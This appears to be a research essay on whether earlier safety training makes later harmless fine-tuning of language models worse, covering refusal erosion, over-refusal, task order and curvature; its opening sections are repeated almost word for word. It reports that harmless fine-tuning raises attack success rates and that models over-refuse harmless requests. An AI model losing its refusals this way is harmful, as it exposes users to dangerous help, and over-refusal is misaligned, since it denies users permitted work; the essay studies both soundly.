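# When earlier safety training makes later harmless fine-tuning worse

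## What would count as safety training making later training worse?

Developers train a large language model in stages. In at least one stage, they usually teach the model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or malware, and to behave in line with values they have chosen. Any stage with that purpose is safety training, and a model that has been through it is an aligned model, however well the training worked. Afterwards, the developer often trains the model further, for example on mathematics or code, or a customer fine-tunes the finished model (trains it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples) for its own business.

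Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on entirely harmless data can still make it answer requests that it used to refuse. Researchers have documented this effect many times since 2023. People sometimes also make a stronger claim, that the model would have turned out better without the earlier safety training. The two claims need different experiments, and researchers have rarely run the one that tests the stronger claim.

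### From pretraining to the customer

The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage of training its Olmo 3 models, so they make a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), in which the model learns to predict how a text continues. A shorter stage of 100 billion tokens, called midtraining, concentrates on code, mathematics and general knowledge, and a third stage extends the length of text that the model can handle. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but no dedicated training yet in following instructions or refusing requests.

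Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer supplies prompts with finished answers, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of those answers. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, a variant that reasons at length before it answers, the team used about 2.27 million examples, roughly 90,000 (4%) of them for safety. Preference training then shows the model two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. For this Olmo model, about 6% of the 200,000 prompts in that stage concerned safety. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and training raises the probability of those that earn more reward, for instance because a program has confirmed that the result of a calculation is correct.

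Safety examples make up a small part of the SFT and preference training data in this pipeline. The RL prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. The model's score on the Olmo team's safety tests still rose from 65.8 after SFT to 67.7 after preference training and 70.7 after RL, so later training without dedicated safety data does not always reduce safety. Safety training can also come before SFT, as in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which reports that the models still gave few harmful answers after SFT on general data alone.

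Customers can add a further stage of training with only a small amount of data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. OpenAI is winding this service down, and its *Deprecations* page says existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes another such service, which lets customers fine-tune models on their own data. According to Lorica's *What I learned from companies training their own models* (2026), Thomson Reuters now puts an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, through several more stages of training. The company's earlier, simpler fine-tuning had improved its target tasks while other capabilities deteriorated.

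### Measuring refusal and over-refusal

To test refusals, researchers send a model a list of harmful requests and have a second model, the judge, read the replies. The usual summary is the attack success rate. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of harmful requests that draw a reply the judge labels unsafe, while some other studies count every reply that is not a refusal. "Attack" is a little misleading, since the request may be plain, with no trick.

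A model can also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. *XSTest* (2023), one of the standard tests for over-refusal, uses safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones. The paper attributes over-refusal to oversensitivity to particular words and phrases.

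Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they answered harmful ones unsafely, and found almost no correlation between the two rates (−0.032). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of harmful requests and refused 11.12% of harmless ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of the harmless requests but answered 29.71% of the harmful ones unsafely. Airavata-7B, a model built for India, did badly on both, refusing 40.70% of the harmless requests and answering 11.70% of the harmful ones unsafely.

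If harmless fine-tuning stops a model from refusing the python question, a raw count of refusals records the change as a loss, even though it helps users. The choice of judge can also affect the results. When Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judge models, over-refusal rates barely changed but the rates of harmful answers varied substantially, so I would not put much weight on a gap of two or three points between two models in a single study.

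## What would count as safety training making later training worse?

Developers train a large language model in stages, and they usually use at least one stage to teach it to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or malware, and to act in line with the values they have chosen for it. Any stage with that purpose is safety training, and a model that has been through it is an aligned model, even if the training worked badly. Training often continues afterwards. The developer may train the model on mathematics or code, and a customer may fine-tune the finished model (train it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples) for its own business.

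Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on entirely harmless data can make it answer requests that it used to refuse. Researchers have documented this many times since 2023. People sometimes add a stronger claim, that the model would have ended up better off without the earlier safety training. Testing that claim requires a different experiment, which researchers have rarely run.

### From pretraining to the customer

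The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage of their training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), in which the model learns to predict how a text continues. A shorter stage of 100 billion tokens, called midtraining, concentrates on code, mathematics and general knowledge, and another stage extends the length of text the model can handle. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but no dedicated training yet in following instructions or refusing requests.

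Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer supplies prompts with finished answers, and training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of those answers. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, a variant that reasons at length before it answers, the team used about 2.27 million examples, roughly 90,000 (4%) of them for safety. Preference training then shows the model two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. About 6% of the team's 200,000 prompts for this stage concerned safety. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and training raises the probability of those that earn more reward, for instance because a program has confirmed the result of a calculation.

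Safety examples make up a small share of the SFT and preference training data in this pipeline. The RL prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, but not safety. The model's score on the Olmo team's safety tests still rose from 65.8 after SFT to 67.7 after preference training and 70.7 after RL, so later training without dedicated safety data does not always make a model less safe. Safety training can also come before SFT, as in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which reports that the models still gave few harmful answers after SFT on general data alone.

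Customers can add a further stage of training with little data. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements from 50 to 100. OpenAI is winding this service down, and existing customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027, according to its page of retirement dates, *Deprecations*. Fine-tuning continues elsewhere. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service that lets customers fine-tune models on their own data. Thomson Reuters now takes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and puts it through several more stages of training, according to Lorica's *What I learned from companies training their own models* (2026). The company's earlier, simpler fine-tuning had improved its target tasks while other capabilities deteriorated.

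### Measuring refusal and over-refusal

To test refusals, researchers send a model a list of harmful requests and have a second model, the judge, read the replies. They usually summarize the results as an attack success rate. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) define this in *When Safety Routing Breaks* as the share of harmful requests that get a reply the judge labels unsafe, while some other studies count every reply that is not a refusal. The word "attack" is a little misleading, since the requests may not involve any trick.

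A model can also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which contains the word "kill" but only asks how to stop a computer program. *XSTest* (2023), a standard test for over-refusal, uses safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones. Its results suggested that models were oversensitive to particular words and phrases.

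*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they answered harmful ones unsafely, and found almost no correlation between the two rates (−0.032). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests and answered 0.30% of harmful ones unsafely. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of the harmless requests but answered 29.71% of the harmful ones unsafely. Airavata-7B did badly on both measures, with 40.70% over-refusal and 11.70% unsafe answers.

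If harmless fine-tuning stops a model from refusing the python question, a raw count of refusals treats the change as damage even though it helps users. The choice of judge model can also change the results. When Al Hasan and Biswas compared two judges, over-refusal rates were highly stable but the rates of harmful answers varied substantially, so a gap of two or three points between two tested models in a single study is weak evidence.

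### The finding of 2023

The best-known demonstration that harmless data can weaken refusals comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, each for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with answers. Then they sent the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies that scored 5.

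After Alpaca, that rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. After Dolly, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. (The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.)

Both models are now outdated, and OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but studies from 2026 still find the effect in newer models. Guo and colleagues raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4% by fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after training on school mathematics problems. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that SFT on mathematics and code shifted safety behaviour across four models, including Qwen3-1.7B.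 There are competing explanations for the effect, and the choice of harmless examples also matters, as *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes.

### Forgetting, and the cost of earlier safety training

Qi and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier self. To see what that comparison leaves open, let M be a score for which higher is better, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Let S be the aligned model at the start, N the same model without the safety training, and B the later harmless training. Two differences are then worth keeping apart:

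Forgetting = M(S) − M(S then B)

Cost of earlier safety training = M(N then B) − M(S then B)

Forgetting is a decline in an earlier skill or behaviour caused by later training. By contrast, safety training makes later fine-tuning worse only if a model that had safety training first ends up worse than one that didn't, after both have had the same fine-tuning.

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose the models refuse harmful requests at these rates:

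| Invented example | Before B | After B | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, without safety training | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| S, with safety training | 95% | 60% | 35 points |

The harm from the earlier safety training is 15 − 60 = −45 points, meaning that S scores 45 points higher than it would have without that training. This is true even though forgetting in S is 35 points, which most people would call a serious loss. The safety training would count as harmful only if S's final score were below 15%.

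The harm from safety training equals the fall in S, minus the fall in N, minus the lead that S had over N before B. In the example, that is 35 − 5 − 75 = −45. Safety training would have done harm only if S had fallen by more than 80 points. A steeper fall in the aligned model is therefore not evidence of harm by itself. It is steeper partly because S has 95 points to lose and N has only 20.

By this measure, Qi and colleagues found 15.8 points of forgetting in Llama-2-7b-Chat after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Their before-and-after comparison has no N, so it can't show how much, if at all, earlier safety training made the fine-tuning worse.

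A fair N would be not a base model, which lacks training in following instructions as well as in refusing, but a model with the same SFT and preference training minus the safety examples. Ettinger and colleagues built a pair somewhat like this while choosing their data. From the same checkpoint, they trained one model on 100,000 reasoning examples and another on those plus up to 100,000 safety examples. The average over nine tests of general ability was 39.2 without the safety data and 40.9 with it, although MBPP, a programming test, fell from 34.7 to 33.1. The second model also saw more data in total, and neither went through a later stage B, so the pair is only a starting point for measuring how safety training affects later training.

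Other experimental designs test related questions. Guo and colleagues compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as released with copies trained on 256 or about 10,000 additional safety examples. Since the released model already refuses most harmful requests, that comparison measures any harm from adding to Meta's own safety training. An experiment that swaps the order of safety and task training tests whether the same material works better in a different sequence, not the effect of leaving the safety material out.

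This harm closely resembles negative transfer, a concept from older research on transfer learning, which studies how training on one task affects another. In negative transfer, earlier training leaves a model worse at a later task, or worse after it, than it would have been without the earlier training. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) defines the "negative transfer gap" as the test error on the later task with the earlier training minus the error without it, so a positive gap means negative transfer. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018) formally defined the idea and concluded that it has to be defined for a specific algorithm. Here too, one way of fine-tuning might expose a harm that another avoids, so a result for B is specific to the data and method used in B.

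### Three things that can get worse

The negative transfer gap concerns error on the later task. Safety training could do damage in three places, and each requires a different M.

The most obvious thing that could get worse is safety after B, which the invented example measures. A careful test would report over-refusal as well as harmful answers, because S could keep a high refusal rate by refusing the python question too.

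For skill at B, M is a score on the later task, such as accuracy in mathematics, and the question is whether N learns mathematics better than S does. Researchers in continual learning, who train one model on a series of tasks, measure this as forward transfer. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) defines it as accuracy on a new task minus the accuracy of a separate model trained on that task alone, averaged over the tasks after the first. The cost is the same kind of comparison with the sign reversed. Forgetting corresponds to a large negative value of backward transfer, which *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) defines as the effect of learning a new task on performance at an earlier one.

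Plasticity is how readily a model learns from further training. It belongs with skill at B but is distinct from it, since S might reach the same final accuracy as N but need twice as many examples. *Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning* (2020) reports forgetting separately from the ability to learn a new task, which it measures from the area under a learning curve. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the extreme case, a model that cannot learn anything new forgets nothing but is useless to a customer.

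The third outcome is how easily the model can be made safe again. To measure this, one gives both finished models the same small dose of new safety examples and compares their refusals afterwards. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after 5,000. But every model in the experiment had safety training before the harmless data, so the result doesn't show how many examples a model without it would have needed. If it would have needed many more, then the earlier training was still helping, even where the refusals had almost disappeared.

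Gradient conflict, which often comes up in the same discussions, describes the direction of training at a given moment. A gradient is the list of changes to the weights that would raise a model's error fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If g<sub>s</sub> is the gradient of the safety error, g<sub>t</sub> is the gradient of the task error, and η is the size of a small training step on the task, then that step changes the safety error by about −η(g<sub>s</sub> · g<sub>t</sub>). When the inner product g<sub>s</sub> · g<sub>t</sub> is negative, the gradients conflict, and improving the task makes safety worse. Such a conflict could help explain why S forgets, but whether the earlier safety training made the result worse still depends on where N would have ended up after the same training.

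## Does the order of safety and task training change the result?

Researchers can test the effect of order by training one copy of a model on safety examples and then on an ordinary task, and another copy on the same material in reverse. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* and found that models forgot safety tasks more than ordinary ones. Their results also show that, for the most part, safety training did not make the models worse at the task that came after it.

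### Nine pairs of tasks in both orders

Ung and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2, because refusals by the chat version could have interfered with their measurements. They chose three capability tasks. ARC has grade-school science questions with four options, CommonsenseQA (CQA) has everyday questions with five options, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 (CQA2) has statements to be answered yes or no.

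In ToxiGenQA, one of the three safety tasks, the model labels statements about demographic groups as toxic or not toxic. BBQ is a multiple-choice test of social bias. When a question leaves out the information needed to answer it, the right choice is "Can't answer". SaFeRDialogues contains graceful responses to people who object to an unsafe remark, and a separate classifier checks the model's own replies for toxicity.

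The team trained the model for 100 steps on each task and averaged the results over three runs with different random seeds. The paper reports 2,261 examples for every task, although its appendix lists 6,306 for SaFeRDialogues. In the table below, the number before each slash is the loss in safety accuracy when the capability task came second. The number after it is the loss in capability accuracy when the safety task came second.

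| Points lost (safety / capability) | ToxiGenQA | BBQ | SaFeRDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 6.9 / 0.1 | 43.5 / 1.0 | 3.2 / 0.4 |
| CQA | 4.0 / −0.1 | 46.9 / 16.9 | 0.8 / 0.0 |
| CQA2 | 38.1 / 9.3 | 13.5 / 7.4 | 4.4 / −1.0 |

The safety loss is larger than the capability loss in all nine pairs, averaging 17.9 points against 3.8, but the pairs differ a lot. BBQ accuracy fell from 98% to 55% after training on ARC. Later training on BBQ lowered ARC accuracy by only 1 point but CQA accuracy by 17. CQA2 accuracy fell to 51.8% after training on ToxiGenQA, which is barely better than guessing on yes-or-no questions.

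The size of the safety loss seems to depend on the format of the answers. ARC, CQA and BBQ all use the same instruction to choose a lettered option, and ToxiGenQA and CQA2 both offer two choices. The three largest safety losses all occurred between tasks with matching formats, and no other pair lost more than 13.5 points. Ung and colleagues suggested that a shared format helped the models keep their capability scores, whereas safety scores fell most when the formats matched.

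One possible reason is that ARC and CQA questions always have an answer, so training on them may teach a model to stop choosing "Can't answer" on BBQ. If it then got every answerable BBQ question right and every unanswerable one wrong, it would score 50% on an evenly split test, close to the 51% and 55% the team measured. The model would be guessing about people based on stereotypes, which is a real failure but quite different from answering a request for malware.

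The losses were also larger on examples about some groups of people than others. The paper's title calls this "biased forgetting", measured as the accuracy lost on examples about one group minus the average loss on the task. It reached 10.1 points for the worst-affected group when CQA2 followed ToxiGenQA. On ToxiGenQA, accuracy fell most on examples about Muslims, whichever capability task followed, and examples about Jewish and Native American people were also repeatedly among the five worst of 13 groups. On BBQ, age and disability were consistently among the worst four of nine categories.

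Some group will always come out worst by chance, so the size of the largest gap is weak evidence by itself. The similar rankings after different capability tasks are better evidence. Kendall's tau measures agreement between rankings and is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.69 between the ToxiGenQA rankings after ARC and after CQA, and 0.46 between those after ARC and after CQA2.

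### Did safety training first hurt the later task?

Ung and colleagues do not list the accuracy of models trained on a capability task alone, but it can be calculated from their figures. A model trained on ARC and then ToxiGenQA scored 77.11% on ARC after losing 0.10 points, so it must have scored 77.21% before the safety training. The figures for models trained on BBQ (76.19 + 1.02) or SaFeRDialogues (76.83 + 0.38) after ARC give the same total. The "trained alone" column below uses this calculation, and the brackets show how much accuracy differed from that column when safety training came first.

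| Capability accuracy (%) | Trained alone | After ToxiGenQA | After BBQ | After SaFeRDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 77.21 | 75.15 (−2.06) | 77.64 (+0.43) | 75.95 (−1.26) |
| CQA | 70.27 | 72.81 (+2.54) | 71.32 (+1.05) | 70.02 (−0.25) |
| CQA2 | 61.08 | 60.60 (−0.48) | 59.43 (−1.65) | 60.17 (−0.91) |

Six of the nine differences are negative, three are positive, and the average is −0.3 points. With 1,221 to 2,541 test questions per task, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point from the choice of questions alone, so differences of this size could easily be noise. These results show little sign that safety training reduced accuracy on the later task.

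The base model is a fair comparison here because the two models differ only in the safety stage. But that stage was short, and it gave the model extra practice at answering questions in a fixed format, which could have hidden a small harm. The results can't answer the same question for safety, because the paper doesn't report the BBQ score of a model trained only on ARC.

### Sharp and wide minima

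Ung and colleagues explain the uneven forgetting by curvature, which is how fast the loss (the error that training reduces) rises as the weights move away from a trained solution. Let θ be the weights after the first task, A, and let Δ be the change in the weights during the second. The loss on A after both tasks is then approximately

L<sub>A</sub>(θ + Δ) ≈ L<sub>A</sub>(θ) + g · Δ + ½ Δ<sup>T</sup>HΔ

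Here g is the gradient of the loss on A, and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature in every direction. If training on A has reached a minimum, g is close to zero and the middle term drops out. The team checked this assumption by looking at the training losses and the size of the gradient updates. What remains has an upper limit:

increase in L<sub>A</sub> ≈ ½ Δ<sup>T</sup>HΔ ≤ ½ λ‖Δ‖<sup>2</sup>

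where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H, the curvature in the steepest direction. A model can therefore forget a lot if it sits in a sharp minimum (large λ) or if later training moves its weights a long way (large ‖Δ‖).

Within this limit, how much a model forgets depends on the direction in which later training moves its weights. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. If later training moves the weights by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 in the steep direction but only by 0.005 in the flat one.

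The team estimated λ for each task from 50 training examples. BBQ and ToxiGenQA had much sharper minima than the three capability tasks. SaFeRDialogues did not, and it was the safety task the models forgot least. Curvature explained 85% of the variation in average forgetting across tasks (R<sup>2</sup> = 0.85).

That fit rests on only six tasks, and two of them, BBQ and ToxiGenQA, are both sharp and badly forgotten. Anything else those two share, such as their focus on demographic groups, would fit about as well. Curvature after the first task also can't explain why ToxiGenQA lost 4 points when CQA followed and 38 when CQA2 did, since λ was the same. CQA2 must have moved the weights further than CQA or in a more damaging direction, and averaging over the later tasks hides this difference.

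The effects of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, partly support the account. A higher rate on the second task caused more forgetting, as the formula suggests. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found the same for SFT in several models. Earlier work had also linked a higher rate on the first task to wider minima and less forgetting. This held only for BBQ and SaFeRDialogues, while the opposite held for ToxiGenQA.

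Guo and colleagues report a more serious complication. They estimated curvature from the gradients of refusal examples and found that safety training made the model flatter, by roughly two orders of magnitude in most layers. Yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still broke its refusals and raised the curvature of one component in the last layer 11-fold. The measure may exaggerate the flattening, because gradients shrink when a model already fits its refusal examples closely. Even so, low measured curvature after safety training doesn't guarantee that refusals will last. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) looks instead at the curvature of the later task, which it argues can bend training towards safety-critical weights.

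Ung and colleagues propose using curvature to choose the order, starting with tasks that have wide minima and ending with those that have sharp ones. For most of their task pairs, that would put safety training last. A customer can't change the order for a finished model, so the team also tried returning to the safety task after the capability task. Training on only 5% of the original safety data, about 113 examples for most tasks, restored nearly all of the lost safety accuracy and slightly reduced accuracy on the capability task. The reduction was largest on CQA2.

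### What theory predicts about task order

Research on continual learning has looked for the best order in which to learn any set of tasks. Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, analysed a simple linear network that learns each task completely before moving on to the next. A new task overwrites what the network had learned about the kinds of input that the task uses and leaves the rest alone. Averaged over randomly generated tasks, the total error at the end is

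error = ‖C<sub>out</sub><sup>1/2</sup>(I − (I + U)<sup>−1</sup>C<sub>in</sub>)‖<sup>2</sup>

where C<sub>in</sub> records how much the inputs of each pair of tasks overlap, C<sub>out</sub> records how similar their correct outputs are, and I is the identity matrix. U is the part of C<sub>in</sub> above the diagonal, which lists each overlap once, in the row of the earlier task. That is how order enters the formula.

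With two tasks, the formula simplifies to p<sup>2</sup>(1 + p<sup>2</sup> − 2pr), where p is the overlap in inputs and r is the similarity in outputs. All of this error is on the task learned first, where an untrained network would have an error of 1. If the inputs are very similar (p = 0.9) but the correct outputs are unrelated (r = 0), the error is 1.47, which is worse than an untrained network's. With the same inputs and matching outputs (r = 1), it is 0.008. So tasks interfere most when they look alike but need different answers, which fits the heavy losses between tasks with matching formats in the Llama 2 experiment.

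The simplified formula also gives the same error whichever task comes first, so the asymmetry between safety and capability must come from something the linear model leaves out. One possible source is pretraining, during which a base model may already have learned much of the science in ARC.

In this theory, order matters only with three or more tasks. Li and Hiratani derive two rules of thumb, to begin with the least typical task and end with the most typical, and to put dissimilar tasks next to each other. In an example with five tasks, each similar to its neighbours in a chain, training in chain order was among the worst options, with about seven times the error of the best order. Both rules also worked on average in tests with small image classifiers. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) had already found that alternating between two kinds of task minimized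 forgetting in sequences of four and six tasks.

Li and Hiratani say their rules still need testing on language models, among other areas, and *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) says the role of task order is not yet fully understood. If safety is the least typical task in a pipeline, the first rule would put it at the start, where the Llama 2 models forgot it most. The rule minimizes the total error over all tasks, so a developer who cares more about refusals than about a few points of accuracy on science questions has good reason to ignore it.

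### Newer models

The Llama 2 experiment briefly trained a small, now-old model and measured safety mostly through classification. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, extended the experiment to models that already refuse harmful requests. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on code, German summarization and science questions, with 5,000 examples of each, in all six orders. Then they sent the models 240 harmful requests.

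Llama's attack success rate rose from 5.8% to between 19.6% and 52.1%, depending on the order. Mistral's started at 52.1% and ended between 57.9% and 76.2%. Orders that ended with science questions produced the highest rates on average. In Llama, science questions raised the rate only to 10.4% when they came first, but models trained on them last averaged 47.7%. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain this, since repeating one order with three seeds gave a standard deviation of only 2.5 points.

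Llama's over-refusal rate on one test also fell, from 72.4% to an average of 12.3%, an improvement for users. Safety training came first in every sequence, so the experiment tested the order of the later tasks, not the effect of moving safety training to the end. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed safety examples into every stage and kept the model's outputs on those examples close to its original outputs, Llama's attack success rate stayed at or below 2.1% in all six orders.

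Which order is worse can depend on the training method. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) tested two orders of four tasks on LLaMA-3.1-8B. With randomly selected training examples, the attack success rate was 7.8% for the first order and 15.5% for the second. With a method that penalizes changes to important weights, the first order was worse, with a rate of 15.5% compared with 12.8% for the second.

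Other skills can fade just as unevenly. *ACLArena* (2026) trained agents in several stages. One model's score on a search test fell from 45.2 to 14.6 as soon as training moved on to online shopping tasks, while its shopping score later fell only from 34.0 to 29.6. Safety may therefore be just one of several skills that are easily lost in later training.

Guo and colleagues compared how later fine-tuning affects refusal and a skill. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SciQ, a set of science questions, and then on 100 everyday instructions, which reduced its SciQ accuracy from 90.9% to 77.4%. In models with additional safety training, the same 100 instructions caused a much larger change, raising the attack success rate from 0% to between 59.6% and 85.7%. However, the model had scored 92.6% on SciQ before any of this training, so the experiment compares a skill the model already had with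 a behaviour that developers add late. The Llama 2 results may have the same weakness.

Fully swapping the training order in a newer model gave the opposite result. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used preference training to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more helpful and more harmless, in both orders and with two datasets. They measured how often the trained model favoured the better of two answers more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change.

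| Accuracy (%) | Trained first | After the other goal followed | Trained second |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 67.0 | 61.4 | 59.7 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 66.1 | 55.4 | 57.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness | 95.6 | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 67.3 | 57.4 | 58.7 |

Helpfulness fell by about 10 points in both datasets when harmlessness training followed. With the order reversed, harmlessness fell by 5.6 points in one dataset and did not fall in the other. These results differ from the Llama 2 results, possibly because both goals here involve preferences between whole answers, so neither has the advantage of a familiar quiz format.

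The last column also suggests that earlier safety training may make later helpfulness training less effective. Helpfulness scores were 57.8% and 58.7% when helpfulness training came after harmlessness training, compared with 66.1% and 67.3% when it came first. These gaps of 8.3 and 8.6 points are much larger than any in the Llama 2 experiment.

Training order affects the results for different reasons in the two datasets. In HH-RLHF, harmlessness training had lowered helpfulness to 38.1% before helpfulness training began. The model then gained 19.7 points, more than the 16.1 it gained when helpfulness came first, so it learned readily but started from a lower score. Harmlessness was reduced in a similar way when it was trained second, which suggests that the two goals conflict rather than that safety training has a special effect.

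PKU-SafeRLHF gives stronger evidence of harm to later learning. When helpfulness training came second, helpfulness started at 51.4% and gained only 7.3 points, compared with 17.3 when it came first. But the model's average preference for the more helpful answer ended up stronger when harmlessness training came first (1.58 versus 0.62), so the two measures conflict. The experiment used a single seed, and the original model already had Meta's safety training, so any harm comes from adding more.

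Whether a goal is trained last often matters more than whether it concerns safety. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) argues that training in sequence favours the most recent objective and proposes training on both together. *OrthAlign* (2025) tries to keep updates for different goals from interfering, but still found this pattern. The harmless rate was 92.7% when harmlessness was trained last and 88.1% when it was trained first. The helpfulness win rate was 71.1% when helpfulness was trained last and 61.9% when it was trained first.

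The content of the safety data matters too. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that safety training lasted longest when its examples were least similar to the later task. The harmlessness data in PKU-SafeRLHF produced a preference about 15 times as strong as the harmlessness data in HH-RLHF did, and later helpfulness training left it intact.

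## Does heavier safety training lead to a steeper fall later?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models trained on more safe examples started out safer than those trained on fewer, but ended up less safe after brief training on unsafe examples. They attribute this to elasticity, a tendency of aligned models to return to their pretrained behaviour when trained further. In their account, a pretrained model is hard to move away from its original behaviour (resistance), and it returns faster the farther it has been moved (rebound).

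In the clearest report of extra safety training leaving a model worse off, models with more safety training finished below the others after the same fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning data was deliberately opposed to the safety training, not harmless, and another team that repeated the test in 2026 did not report that the models with more safety training finished lower.

### Models as compressors

The theory behind elasticity treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A program can use the model's predictions to give likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes. A token with probability p takes about −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, so one with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. The average code length equals the usual training loss, apart from the unit, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well.

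Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a branching tree of tokens. A model of limited size keeps only the top layers of the tree and uses the best possible code for what is left. They then consider a model trained on three datasets together: pretraining data D<sub>p</sub>, alignment data D<sub>a</sub> and later fine-tuning data D<sub>t</sub>. Let k be the size of D<sub>p</sub> divided by the size of D<sub>a</sub>, and let l be the size of D<sub>t</sub> divided by the size of D<sub>a</sub>. If γ<sub>p</sub> and γ<sub>a</sub> are the code lengths for the pretraining and alignment data, each minus a constant, the theorem on the team's project page at Peking University is

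dγ<sub>a</sub>/dl = Θ(−k · dγ<sub>p</sub>/dl), with dγ<sub>a</sub>/dl > 0 and dγ<sub>p</sub>/dl < 0

where Θ means "of the same order as". Adding later data makes the alignment data harder to predict and the pretraining data slightly easier, and the change for the alignment data is about k times as large. Since pretraining uses far more data than alignment, k is very large in practice.

An invented example shows where the factor k comes from. The pretraining data contains 1,000 stories, 1,000 refusals and 1,000 sums. Safety training adds 100 refusals, and later fine-tuning adds 10 sums. A model that learns the exact mix gives refusals a probability of 1,100/3,100 before the sums are added and 1,100/3,110 afterwards, so the code for a refusal gets 0.0046 bits longer. The average code for the pretraining data gets 0.00014 bits shorter, because the added sums partly restore the original balance.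 The change for refusals is about 33 times as large, close to k = 3,000/100 = 30.

Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, with a larger dataset as a stiffer spring. Pulling on the chain puts the same force on every spring, but the stiffer ones stretch less.

The theorem assumes that D<sub>t</sub> is much smaller than D<sub>a</sub>, and that D<sub>a</sub> is much smaller than D<sub>p</sub>. It also assumes that the probabilities in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few sequences are far more common than the rest, and that the parameters are the same for every dataset. The team names this as the main limitation of its theory.

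The pretraining data must also contain text like the alignment data and the later data, as in the example, and the direction of the effect depends on this. Another version of the theorem treats the three datasets as unrelated. Its proof defines γ with the opposite sign, as a constant minus the code length, and shows that γ rises for the alignment data. This means the later data makes the alignment data easier to compress, but the paper concludes the opposite. This can happen because adding an unrelated dataset to a mix dominated by pretraining data makes the mix flatter, and a flatter mix better predicts data that pretraining did not cover.

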